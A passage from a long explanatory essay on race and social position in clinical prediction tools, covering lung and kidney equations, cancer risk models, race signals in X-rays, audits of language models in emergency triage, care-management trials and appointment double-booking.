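| Impaired breathing without blocked airways | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive lung disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
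| Moderate to severe impairment under workers' compensation rules | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Ineligible for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures cover adults who work with dust or fumes, many of whom don't want to be firefighters. The pay figures are also projections. Khazanchi and others have called for compensating people whose disability ratings the old equations may have kept too low, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group that has adopted the new equation.

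The effect on surgery is harder to assess. Before removing part of a lung to treat cancer, a surgeon has to judge whether the patient can manage with what remains. Researchers have found that surgeons are less likely to recommend the operation for Black patients when they see race-neutral results. Some patients could lose their best chance of a cure, while others could avoid an operation their lungs would not tolerate. According to *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, the race-adjusted equations were no better than the race-neutral ones at predicting complications after surgery, so the old results don't seem to have been safer to rely on.

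The accuracy of the new diagnoses is still in dispute. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that, in one group of patients, the new equation increased the number of Black people classified as having restriction (lungs that hold too little air) by nearly 40%. The researchers think the old equations had hidden these impairments. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* points out that the same kind of change could be overdiagnosis, because expected values fit the data less well when the equation leaves out race.

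The old and new equations predict symptoms, hospital stays and deaths about equally well, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that comparing such predictions is a poor way to choose between them. They tried a deliberately bad equation that gave everyone the same expected lung volume, whatever their age or height. In one national survey, it scored 0.787 for predicting death within ten years, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new equation scored 0.640 and the old ones 0.604. The bad equation probably did so well because old people have lower lung volumes and are more likely to die.

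Calibration across groups is a better argument for the change in clinics. In 2012 Peter Burney and Richard Hooper found that Black and White people with the same raw lung volume had the same risk of death. A given race-neutral score therefore indicates the same risk in both groups, while a race-specific score can make a Black patient look healthier than a White patient with the same risk.

The race-specific scores had a different advantage, demographic parity. They compared each person with others of the same race, so similar shares of each group fell below any cut-off, which protected Black job applicants. No score can have both calibration and parity while average lung volumes differ between groups and the same volume carries the same risk in each. A doctor has good reason to want calibration, and a job applicant may prefer parity, so a clinic and an employer might reasonably use different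 equations.

The new equation also contains an assumption about the causes of the racial gap. In the example, it raised the Black woman's expected value by 0.3 litres, which is 60% of the 0.5-litre gap between the old values. If the expected value is meant to show how well her lungs would work if she had lived in the same conditions as White women, the equation implies that worse conditions cause 60% of the gap. Using national survey data, Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that conditions actually account for 62% of the gap for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults.

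These numbers result from giving the four groups equal weight, and nobody chose them. In earlier research on the same survey, Adibi and Sadatsafavi attributed to social conditions only 26.3% of the gap between Black and White adults and 6.6% of the gap between Asian and White adults. Those estimates may be too low if the survey missed important conditions, such as the air people breathed as children. But calling the new equation "race-neutral" makes it easy to overlook that it includes an assumption about how much of these gaps social conditions explain.

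### The case for keeping race

Race adjustment made Black patients' kidneys and lungs look healthier, so removing it generally brought them more care. Removing race from cancer prediction models often has the opposite effect. A model that includes race may give Black patients higher risk scores, and therefore more screening, than one that leaves it out.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give the best-explained example in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. Two of them led the research on the care-management algorithm and on knee pain, so they take racial bias seriously. They predicted who would develop bowel cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, most of them recruited at community health centres.

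A family history of bowel cancer is a well-known warning sign. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of White participants, although Black participants had more cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't know. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, presumably because many people with affected relatives were counted as having no family history.

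A model without race gives family history the same weight for everyone, so it treats a missing family history as stronger evidence of low risk than it is for Black patients, and underestimates their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the top-scoring half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%. The model's overall ability to rank people by risk hardly improved, from 0.606 to 0.613 on the scale above, so the main benefit was more accurate risk levels for each group.

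*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that predicted whether bowel cancer would return after surgery in 4,230 Californians. Without race, the model missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among White patients. Including race changed those rates to 9.2% and 7.9%. The researchers conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

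The model with race caught more recurrences in minority groups partly by flagging many more people. Among Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, missed recurrences fell from 10.0% to 1.6%, but false alarms rose from 64.4% to 81.9% of those whose cancer did not return. This may be a good trade, since a missed recurrence is far worse than an unnecessary test. For Black patients, adding race improved calibration but made the model slightly worse at ranking them by risk. It also slightly lowered their net benefit, which weighs the recurrences a model finds against its false alarms, from 72.5% to 70.9%.

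*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compared two versions of a tool that helps decide which women need more frequent breast cancer screening or extra scans. Among women who later developed advanced cancer, the version without race put fewer Black and Hispanic women, and more Asian and White women, in the higher-risk categories. Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

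In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries by Adibi and Sadatsafavi's team, 75.3% were comfortable with race as an input to clinical calculators, and only 12.8% thought doctors should never use race or ethnicity in their decisions. For lung tests, 40.0% preferred the race-specific equations and 28.2% the race-averaged one. Specialists differed: in a survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% race-averaged ones. Reformers therefore can't assume that patients want race removed, although public support doesn't make an equation fair.

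### Measuring what race stands in for

Opponents of race adjustment can accept most of these results. They argue that race predicts illness because it stands in for other things, such as pollution, diet or poor records, and that researchers should measure those directly. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, a paper on reforms in the American veterans' health service, calls the race factors in lung equations poor proxies for the causes of lung damage. Two Black patients would get the same adjustment even if one grew up beside a forest and the other beside a refinery.

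The case for removing race is strongest when a better measurement already exists. Laboratories can test for cystatin C, a blood protein that, like creatinine, indicates how well the kidneys filter. *Diagnostic challenges of diabetic kidney disease* reports that an equation using both is closer to measured kidney function than the new creatinine equation, and differs less in accuracy between racial groups. The revised birth calculator similarly leaves out race and includes whether the woman takes medicine for chronic high blood pressure.

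The bowel cancer study is a harder case because Zink and colleagues' results held when they added education, income and health insurance, so these usual measures of social position did not replace race. Their model lacked accurate family histories. Better interviews might provide them for some patients, but others may have relatives who were never diagnosed. A clinic that removed race before improving its records would screen fewer of the Black patients who need screening.

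Address is often the easiest information to obtain as a substitute for race, but only 47.1% of people in the international survey were comfortable with a calculator that used their postcode. Race is also a crude measurement. Depending on the algorithm, between 22.1% and 42.9% of respondents did not identify with the racial categories it offered. In the data used to develop the lung equations, investigators assigned a single race to everyone from certain study sites.

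This evidence doesn't support a general rule for either removing race or keeping it. Removing race is easiest to defend when the race adjustment delays care or when a better measurement is available. The case for keeping it, at least for now, is strongest when race is the only available sign that a patient's records understate their risk.

### How far the change has spread

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight algorithms that have lost their race adjustments since 2020. But McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, reports that five years after the release of the new kidney equation, American health systems have adopted it unevenly.

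Lung tests are especially slow to change. The owner of an online calculator can replace it in a day, but hospitals have to modernise their laboratories to use the new lung equation, and doctors have to learn to interpret the results. The Digital Medicine Society reported that in a New York City programme, five of the eight institutions that chose to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024. A coalition of health systems around Philadelphia moved faster. By October 2024, it had removed race from its kidney, lung and birth tools and from its guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). Some of the delay elsewhere is deliberate. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) found many doctors and hospital systems fighting to keep their race-adjusted tools.

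Revising a formula can have little effect if doctors rarely use it. New York hospitals in the same programme found that their staff barely used the birth calculator, yet race still influenced how doctors advised women about labour after a caesarean. The hospitals therefore focused on these conversations, and encouraged doctors to make the decision together with the patient.

### Patients the kidney correction missed

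Some opponents of removing race from the kidney equation said that doing so would not resolve disparities in kidney disease. Vanessa Grubbs, a kidney specialist who campaigned for the change, told Oza that the transplant results show it did reduce some of them. Both claims are right, because the correction could reach only some patients.

Only 27% of Black transplant candidates received a waiting-time credit, which required an old blood test showing that they would have qualified earlier. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed this process for 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Staff gave credits to 109 of them, totalling 298.5 years, including 21 years for one patient. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory records, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

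Patients with the least access to doctors were the least able to prove that the old equation had harmed them. Some have no early records because they first learn of their disease when their kidneys fail, which doctors call "crashing onto dialysis". Others have records scattered across several hospitals, and some transplant centres have more staff than others to search for them. Khazanchi worries that the policy favours people who had regular care over those who became very ill quickly, and may therefore have made some inequities slightly worse.

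The credits also affected only part of the transplant system. *Sociodemographic Disparities in Adults with Kidney Failure* combined earlier studies and found that Black patients had 20% lower odds than White patients of getting onto the waiting list. It found no clear difference in transplants from dead donors, whose kidneys are distributed through the list. The largest gap was in transplants from living donors, where Black patients' odds were 60% lower. Those kidneys usually come from a relative or friend who is healthy enough to donate and can afford the time off work, and moving up the waiting list doesn't help a patient find such a donor.

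## Whether a model can be made blind to social position

Unlike the short kidney equation, an AI model may have hundreds of features, and together they can reveal a category its developers deleted. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalised odds, argued that because of it, a model doesn't become fair just by ignoring which group people belong to.

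### How a deleted category comes back

An invented city has 1,000 equally ill patients, half of them Black and half White. 80% of the Black patients and 20% of the White patients live in the eastern postcode, and the rest live in the western one. In both postcodes, 60% of Black patients and 20% of White patients have public insurance. Hospitals spend $10,200 a year on each Black patient and $12,000 on each White patient, the same $1,800 gap as in the care-management case. Developers delete the race column and train a model to predict spending from postcode and insurance alone.

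| Postcode and insurance | Black patients | White patients | Share Black | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, public | 240 | 20 | 92% | $10,340 |
| East, private | 160 | 80 | 67% | $10,800 |
| West, public | 60 | 80 | 43% | $11,230 |
| West, private | 40 | 320 | 11% | $11,800 |

At best, the model predicts the average spending in each row. Its predictions then average $10,710 for Black patients and $11,490 for White patients, so $780 of the $1,800 gap remains. With postcode as the only feature, about $650 would remain. Each additional feature that correlates with race can restore a little more of the gap. The model never infers anyone's race, and the 20 White patients in the first row get the same low prediction as their Black neighbours.

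The postcode does this damage only because it helps the model predict the label. If the developers had trained the model to predict illness, which is equal in all four rows, postcode and insurance would have made no difference to the predictions. This fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that such features do the most harm when the labels are wrong.

Auditors sometimes exploit redundant encoding on purpose. When they have no record of people's race, they can estimate it from surname and address with a formula that health researchers originally developed. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give it as

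P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*) / Σ P(*r′* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r′*)

P(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of group *r* who live in area *g*. The denominator sums the product of these two shares over all groups. Suppose 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are White. For a woman with that surname in the eastern postcode, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the chance that she is Black rises from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%.

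These guesses can mislead an audit. An auditor in the invented city who counts everyone in the east as Black and everyone in the west as White will be right about 80% of patients, but she will find average spending of $10,560 and $11,640, a gap of $1,080 instead of $1,800, because each of her groups includes people from the other. Xin and colleagues show that mislabelling generally mixes groups in this way, even when most of the labels are right. In their data on car insurance in North Carolina, the errors also varied with an area's racial mix and wealth, so an audit could overstate a gap as well as understate it.

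### Race in an X-ray

A developer can check a spreadsheet for columns that might reveal a patient's social position, but can't do the same with a medical image. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), a team led by Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, trained ordinary image models to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists can't do by looking at the images. On chest X-rays, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, where 0.5 would be chance.

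The researchers tested the obvious explanations for how the models recognised race. Body mass index predicted race hardly better than chance, at 0.55, and breast density and the mix of diseases did only slightly better, at 0.61. The models still recognised race in images filtered so heavily that a person could barely tell they were X-rays. Developers therefore cannot remove the information about race by cropping out one part of the image.

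A model that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease, but it may if race is a helpful shortcut in the training data, for example because most of one group's X-rays happened to show no disease. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), mainly on chest X-rays from several hospitals. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups.

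Developers can try to remove the signal during training. In one method, they train a second network to predict a patient's race from the model's internal numbers, and they penalise the model whenever the prediction is correct. This requires records of the training patients' race. Yang's team found that such methods could produce models that were accurate and fair on data from the hospital where they were trained.

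That fairness often failed to carry over to other hospitals. A new hospital has different scanners, different patients and different ways of recording disease, any of which can undo the fairness developers achieved on the original data. The team found that choosing models that encoded the least demographic information often gave fairer results at new hospitals than choosing those with the smallest fairness gaps on the original data. Removing demographic information was therefore worthwhile, but a hospital that buys such a model still has to test it on its own patients.

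### Adding a sentence to a triage note

Language models read notes written in ordinary English, where almost any sentence can reveal a patient's social position. Researchers have tested these models most thoroughly on emergency triage. Most American emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1, for someone who needs immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for someone who needs no tests or procedures.

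Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, drew up 32 proxies that shouldn't affect a patient's triage rating, including insurance, housing, local crime and how the patient arrived. Each proxy had a favourable sentence and an unfavourable one. Zhang had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rate the patients in 220 public records from a Boston hospital with no added sentence, with the favourable one and with the unfavourable one.

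For about three quarters of the proxies, the average ratings under the two sentences differed by more than chance would explain. With some other proxies, both sentences moved the ratings in the same direction, as if mentioning the topic was enough to change them. The model gave more urgent ratings when patients arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients were more likely to come by ambulance than Black patients of the same recorded urgency, so the model could favour White patients without using the word "White".

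However, some of the sentences contain more than social information. The uninsured patient "reports delaying care due to cost concerns", and the ambulance patient had trouble finding transport. A good nurse might well worry more about someone whose treatment was delayed, so a more urgent rating isn't clearly a mistake.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used simpler phrases and tested ten models on 352 visits by children. The table shows how often a phrase changed the rating given by Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model.

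| Added phrase | Rating became less urgent | Rating became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| No insurance | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Arrived by private vehicle | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Arrived by ambulance, crew called ahead | 5.4% | 27.6% |

These effects are large, especially since the instructions told the model to ignore insurance and housing. Any mention of insurance led the model to treat children as less urgent, and the drop was larger for insured children than for uninsured ones. The ambulance result is harder to judge because crews tend to call ahead about serious cases. Aljohani and colleagues therefore call every change "counterfactual sensitivity" and reserve "potential bias" for changes with no clinical justification.

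Bigger and more specialised models weren't steadier. Across all the phrases, ratings changed 16% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and about 41% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, and for one version of MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material. The steadiest model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on more than 117,000 triage cases, with ratings that changed only 5% of the time.

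A model could become blind to social position by ignoring everything added to a note. To rule that out, the researchers added findings that ought to matter. When they wrote that the child was having a seizure, the retrained model raised the urgency in every case, while the original did so in 86%. But the retrained model learned from nurses' ratings, and studies of human triage have found differences by race, language and insurance, which a model could reproduce consistently.

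### Five copies of a model discuss a patient

Some developers now have several copies of a language model discuss a case before answering, hoping that errors will cancel out. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether racial differences cancel out too. The researchers took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each that differed by only one word, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male".

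Each team had five copies of the same model. The copies first rated the patient separately, then read one another's ratings and revised their own twice, and a final step combined the results. The researchers used five models and four layouts, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In one layout every copy saw all the others' ratings, and in the other three the copies formed a ring, a chain or a hub with spokes.

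In 57 of the 60 runs, the average rating was more urgent for the Black versions, and in the other three there was no difference. The gaps were small, averaging between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. For example, one team rated 360 pairs and gave the Black version a more urgent rating in 23, the White version a more urgent rating in 6, and both versions the same rating in the rest. The difference of 17, divided by 360, gives a gap of 0.047, equivalent to moving about one patient in 21 up a level.

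One patient had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of cardiac arrest. All five copies gave the White version a 3. Three gave the Black version a 2, and the other two agreed after one round of discussion. Anyone who read either discussion alone would have seen a team reach a sensible consensus. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because the difference shows up only when someone compares the two versions.

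In a further experiment, two of the models explained their ratings. None of the 1,983 explanations behind differing ratings mentioned race, so reading them wouldn't have shown that race played a part. Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or hiding the patient's race from it, moved the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the earlier ratings already contained the difference. Warning every copy about stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

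Giving each copy a different version of the patient worked much better. When every copy received all the others' ratings, the gap between the copies given a Black patient and a White one was 67% to 94% smaller than the original gap. A simpler remedy is to withhold the patient's race from every copy. Changing the word then can't change the answer, and accuracy stayed about the same in these tests. The more elaborate method might be useful when the rest of the note reveals the patient's race, though the experiment didn't test this.

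### What a changed answer means

Wang and colleagues argue that giving Black patients a more urgent rating can do harm, even if it might seem to correct for care they have missed elsewhere. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient up makes others wait, and unnecessary tests and admissions carry risks. The researchers also object in principle to care that depends on who a patient is rather than what the patient needs.

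The principle is sound, but their data make the harm hard to establish. In the 60 cases where they could compare the models with the urgency recorded at the hospital, every model rated more than a third as less urgent than the record did. Because the models generally underrated urgency, a shift towards a more urgent rating often brought them closer to the record, and four of the five made slightly smaller errors on the Black versions. In those cases the White patient has grounds for complaint, because that patient's rating should also have been more urgent. The average error was also between 0.7 and 1.0 of a level, at least ten times the racial gap.

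Counting changed answers can also mislead. In an earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) swapped patients' gender in more than 9,000 emergency cases, and between 9.9% and 43.8% of ratings changed, depending on the model. They point out that the share of ratings that change doesn't measure equality between groups. If a swap makes 10% of ratings more urgent and 10% less urgent by the same amount, a fifth of patients get a different answer but the group averages are still equal.

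Language models also change their answers when nothing in the question has changed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) measured this by asking the same question repeatedly. Changing the patient's race or sex altered answers only slightly more often than asking the same question again. The study also used two patient names for each group. One model seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. Todd Walsh, the other White man, got much the same ratings as patients in the other groups. With only one name per group, the study might have reported a racial bias.

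A model can pass a swap test and still make unequal predictions. The spending model in the invented city would pass perfectly because it has no race column to change, yet its predictions for Black patients are $780 lower. The test holds the rest of the record fixed, including the address, the insurance and the gaps left by missed diagnoses, and much of the inequality lies there. People who hold the structural view would add that race can't be changed on its own, because being Black in America shapes the rest of a person's life.

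The word "Black" and the proxies can shift a model's output in opposite directions. Suppose that, among equally sick patients, 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients arrive by ambulance. If a model responded to arrival as Qwen2.5-7B did, it would move up a level about 2.6 more patients per 100 among White patients than among Black patients. That difference is as large as some of the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in Black patients' favour. The comparison is rough, because the ambulance figures are invented and the two studies used different patients. But a hospital that tested only the word "Black" would conclude that its software favoured Black patients, when the overall effect could be zero.

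### Whether newer models do better

Stated race seems to have a smaller effect on newer models, at least in decisions about pain. Young and Matthews recount that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended significantly different pain treatment by race and gender, while a later study of GPT-4 and Gemini found no such effect. Their own audit of 17 models, from November 2026, made 1,386 comparisons and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, no group's average pain rating differed from White men's by more than 0.17 points out of 10.

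The few differences that stood out within a single model all favoured Black patients, the same direction as in the triage teams. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that companies may have trained their models to respond carefully when a prompt states someone's race. The results on opioids are less certain than those on pain ratings. The audit used only short questions with fixed-format answers, and its commercial models were small or fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

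Consumer products may show a similar pattern. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) found no statistically significant demographic bias. ChatGPT Health made its worst errors with patients who needed emergency care and those who could have stayed at home.

Studies show much less progress on indirect cues. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) found that stigmatising language in a patient's notes pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. One example is "sickler", a word for people with sickle cell disease that earlier research had linked to negative attitudes among emergency doctors. Another 2026 triage study, which Young and Matthews summarise, found that race, language and insurance caused no harmful changes in priority, but that homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use did. A developer can delete a patient's race from a note fairly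 easily, but homelessness and addiction are harder to leave out because a doctor often needs to know about them.

In the pain audit, the choice of model made far more difference than the patient's race or sex. For the same White man, one model recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%. Even the same model, Google's Gemma 3, recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers used it through an online service than when they ran a compressed copy on their own computer. A hospital that relies on a published audit therefore needs to check that the audit tested the version the hospital uses, running in the same way.

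## Whether fairer predictions lead to fairer care

Even after a hospital audits the exact model it uses, the model's score leads to care only if someone acts on it, the hospital has room for another patient, and the patient is able to accept what the hospital offers.

A programme in Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, illustrates each of these steps. In 2017 the county's health service started using a risk model to predict which adults on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, would make avoidable visits to hospital. *Conceptualizing the effective mechanisms of a social needs case management program* explains that the county automatically enrolled high-scoring patients and gave them case managers, who coordinated medical and social services. About 70 case managers had about 90 patients each, so the programme could serve up to 6,000 people at a time, however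 many had high scores. Only about 40% of the patients enrolled ever engaged with it. An audit of the risk model would not cover the case managers' workload or whether patients engaged.

Who sees the score also matters. In Contra Costa, a high score led to enrolment without waiting for a doctor's judgement. The doctors in the care-management study saw the scores but barely corrected for the scores' bias. Clinics feed other scores straight into their appointment software, and patients may never learn that those scores exist.

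### High risk and likely benefit

The benefit of a treatment is the difference between a patient's risk without it and with it. An ordinary risk model estimates only one risk, usually the risk under the care past patients received. The patients at highest risk may not benefit most, though hospitals often assume they will.

Suppose a care programme has 100 places and two groups of patients apply. Those at high risk have a 60% chance of a hospital stay in the next six months. Many of them have nowhere to live, which the programme can't change. Those at medium risk have a 30% chance, mostly because they mix up their medicines, and a nurse can help with that.

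| | Highest-risk patients | Medium-risk patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays per 100 patients without the programme | 60 | 30 |
| Hospital stays per 100 patients with the programme | 58 | 20 |
| Stays that 100 places prevent | 2 | 10 |

A program that used a perfectly accurate risk model would give every place to the highest-risk patients and prevent two hospital stays instead of ten. This could happen even if the model were calibrated for every racial group. If most of the highest-risk patients were Black, Black patients would get most of the places, but the program would help them very little.

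Risk is a better guide when a treatment works about equally well for everyone in relative terms. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a 40% risk by ten percentage points but an 8% risk by only two. Pfohl and colleagues therefore state that accurate prediction suits a fairness goal when benefit rises with risk and there is no limit on how many people can be treated. A cheap drug may meet both conditions. A programme with 100 places fails the second, and checking the first requires comparing similar patients who did and didn't take part.

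### The Camden trial

Researchers made that comparison in Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States, where the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers ran a programme for people who were repeatedly admitted to hospital. Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, tested the programme in a randomised trial of 800 patients. All had at least two chronic conditions and had already been in hospital at least once in the previous six months. About 55% were Black and 30% Hispanic. People who met the criteria made up less than 0.5% of the city's population but accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

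Staff recruited patients in their hospital beds and assigned them at random to the programme or to usual care. After discharge, a team of nurses, social workers and health workers visited the programme's patients at home, went with them to doctors' appointments, and helped them manage their medicines and apply for benefits. On average, these patients each got 7.6 home visits and 8.8 phone calls.

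Within 180 days, 62.3% of the programme's patients had been readmitted to hospital, compared with 61.7% of patients receiving usual care. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Finkelstein and colleagues found that the result was compatible with anything from a fall in readmissions of 6 percentage points to a rise of 7.6. The programme also had no significant effect on days in hospital, costs or deaths.

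The share of the programme's patients who went into hospital was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after enrolment than in the six months before, but admissions fell similarly among patients who got usual care. Staff had picked people at an unusually bad time, and many would have improved anyway, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Without a control group, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the programme. A hospital that adopts a fairer algorithm and then sees the newly selected patients get better could make the same mistake.

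The Coalition wanted every patient to have a home visit within five days of getting home and a doctor's appointment within seven. Only 28% had both on time. Some patients had no stable home or no phone, many had mental health or addiction problems, and doctors had few free appointments. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that connecting such patients with existing services may not be enough.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to reduce health inequality by giving more people access to care management. In the experiment by Obermeyer and colleagues, training the model on a health label nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it scored highest. If the programme those patients enter is no more effective than Camden's, fairer access to it won't keep the additional Black patients out of hospital. They might still benefit in smaller ways. Camden's programme raised the share of patients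 receiving food assistance by 4.6 percentage points, and J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States* lists a follow-up paper that, according to its title, found better care coordination.

Camden's patients were also an extreme group, so the trial doesn't settle whether care management helps people who are less ill or have more stable lives. A reanalysis suggests it might. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) used what staff knew about patients before random assignment to predict who would engage with the programme, then compared the trial's two arms among the 20% most likely to engage. In this group, 19.0% of the programme's patients returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 31.2% under usual care. By 180 days the rates were 53.2% and 66.2%, a difference that could have been due to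 chance. The result is promising but needs another trial, because the group had only 156 people and some of the researchers worked for the Coalition.

If it is right, a hospital could train a model to pick the patients most likely to engage, and each place would prevent more hospital stays. But the people most likely to engage were also less likely to be homeless (3.8%, against 9.8% of all the patients), and none had been arrested in the previous six months. Selecting by benefit would therefore exclude many of the people with the hardest lives, because the programme does in fact do little for them. How much a patient benefits depends partly on what the programme offers, though. A programme that could find people somewhere to live might help homeless patients most.

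### A larger trial in California

Contra Costa also tested its programme in a randomised trial, with a better result. Brown, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of social needs case management on hospital use*, analysed 57,972 enrolments of adults in the top 15% for predicted use of health care. The county offered one group a case manager for 12 months. Over the following year, that group had 11% fewer hospital admissions than the control group, and 28% fewer admissions of the kind that better care might have avoided. It also had about 4% fewer emergency visits, but that difference may have been due to chance.

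These figures cover everyone the county offered a case manager, including the 60% who never engaged. If the programme affected only the 40% who engaged, and they would otherwise have gone into hospital as often as everyone else, an 11% fall overall means a fall of more than a quarter among them.

Differences between the programmes could explain their different results. Contra Costa had less extreme patients than Camden and offered a year of support, while half of Camden's patients were in the programme for about three months or less. The results also conflict less than they first appear to. Camden's patients under usual care averaged 1.54 readmissions in 180 days. An 11% reduction like Contra Costa's would be about 0.17 fewer, and the Camden data are compatible with up to 0.25 fewer. With only 800 patients, the Camden trial could easily have missed an effect as large as Contra Costa's.

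The Californian programme also helped some participants with housing. According to *Rental Housing Deposits and Health Care Use*, it began paying rental deposits in October 2018, typically $1,750 and at most $5,000 per person. A rental deposit was the obstacle that left Young's fictional Sandy facing homelessness. The payments probably explain little of the trial's result, because they began only two months before enrolment in the trial ended. They went only to people who already had a lease and an income, so the poorest could still miss out.

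### Accurate no-show predictions and longer waits

A prediction can also make care worse for the people it describes. Patients often miss appointments, which leaves doctors idle, so some clinics book two people into one slot. Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* how software can do this in two stages. A model first predicts each patient's chance of turning up. A second program then searches for the schedule with the lowest weighted sum of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

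Two patients who each have a 90% chance of coming will both appear 81% of the time, while two who each have a 50% chance will both appear only 25% of the time. The program's optimal schedule therefore tends to put patients who are likely to miss their appointments in overbooked slots or right after them. When these patients do come, they are more likely to wait than someone with a slot to herself.

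Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialist clinic where Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. Using data on about 40,000 of the clinic's appointments, they calculated that the best available scheduling methods would make Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. This result comes from calculation and simulation, so it doesn't measure how long patients waited at clinics that installed such software.

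Removing socioeconomic information from the predictions doesn't solve the problem. Jercich reports in *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients* that the gap in wait times remained when the researchers did this. Shanklin and colleagues add that removing features such as income usually makes the predictions worse and the schedule less efficient as a result.

Samorani and colleagues instead left the predictions alone and changed the second program's objective. Their "race-aware" version minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group would wait longest, rather than everyone's total waiting time. It eliminated the racial gap at a schedule cost similar to the standard method's. They also tried methods that ignored race, but none was both fair and efficient.

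People who put sound prediction first can welcome this result, because the predictions were accurate and the remedy was to use them differently. It is less welcome to anyone who thinks software should never take account of race, because the clinic could close the gap cheaply only by using race, which many fairness rules would exclude.

The remedy is still purely technical, since the clinic continues to double-book and only the waits change. Shannon Harris, one of the researchers, said in a press release that Black patients sometimes miss appointments because of transport problems. A better schedule doesn't solve those problems, but it might keep missed appointments from increasing. Samorani suggests in *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier summary of the research, that long waits may discourage patients, so that they miss more appointments and get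 even worse slots the next time.

*Exploring potential barriers in equitable access to pediatric diagnostic imaging* found a similar pattern in records of real patients at SickKids, a children's hospital. Missed scans and waits of more than an hour both varied with income and the number of caregivers. Researchers are still developing prediction-based double-booking, and the studies reviewed in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mostly compare methods by total waiting, idle time and overtime. A clinic that chose software by these totals could miss differences in how long each group of patients waits.

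### Predictions that help to make themselves true

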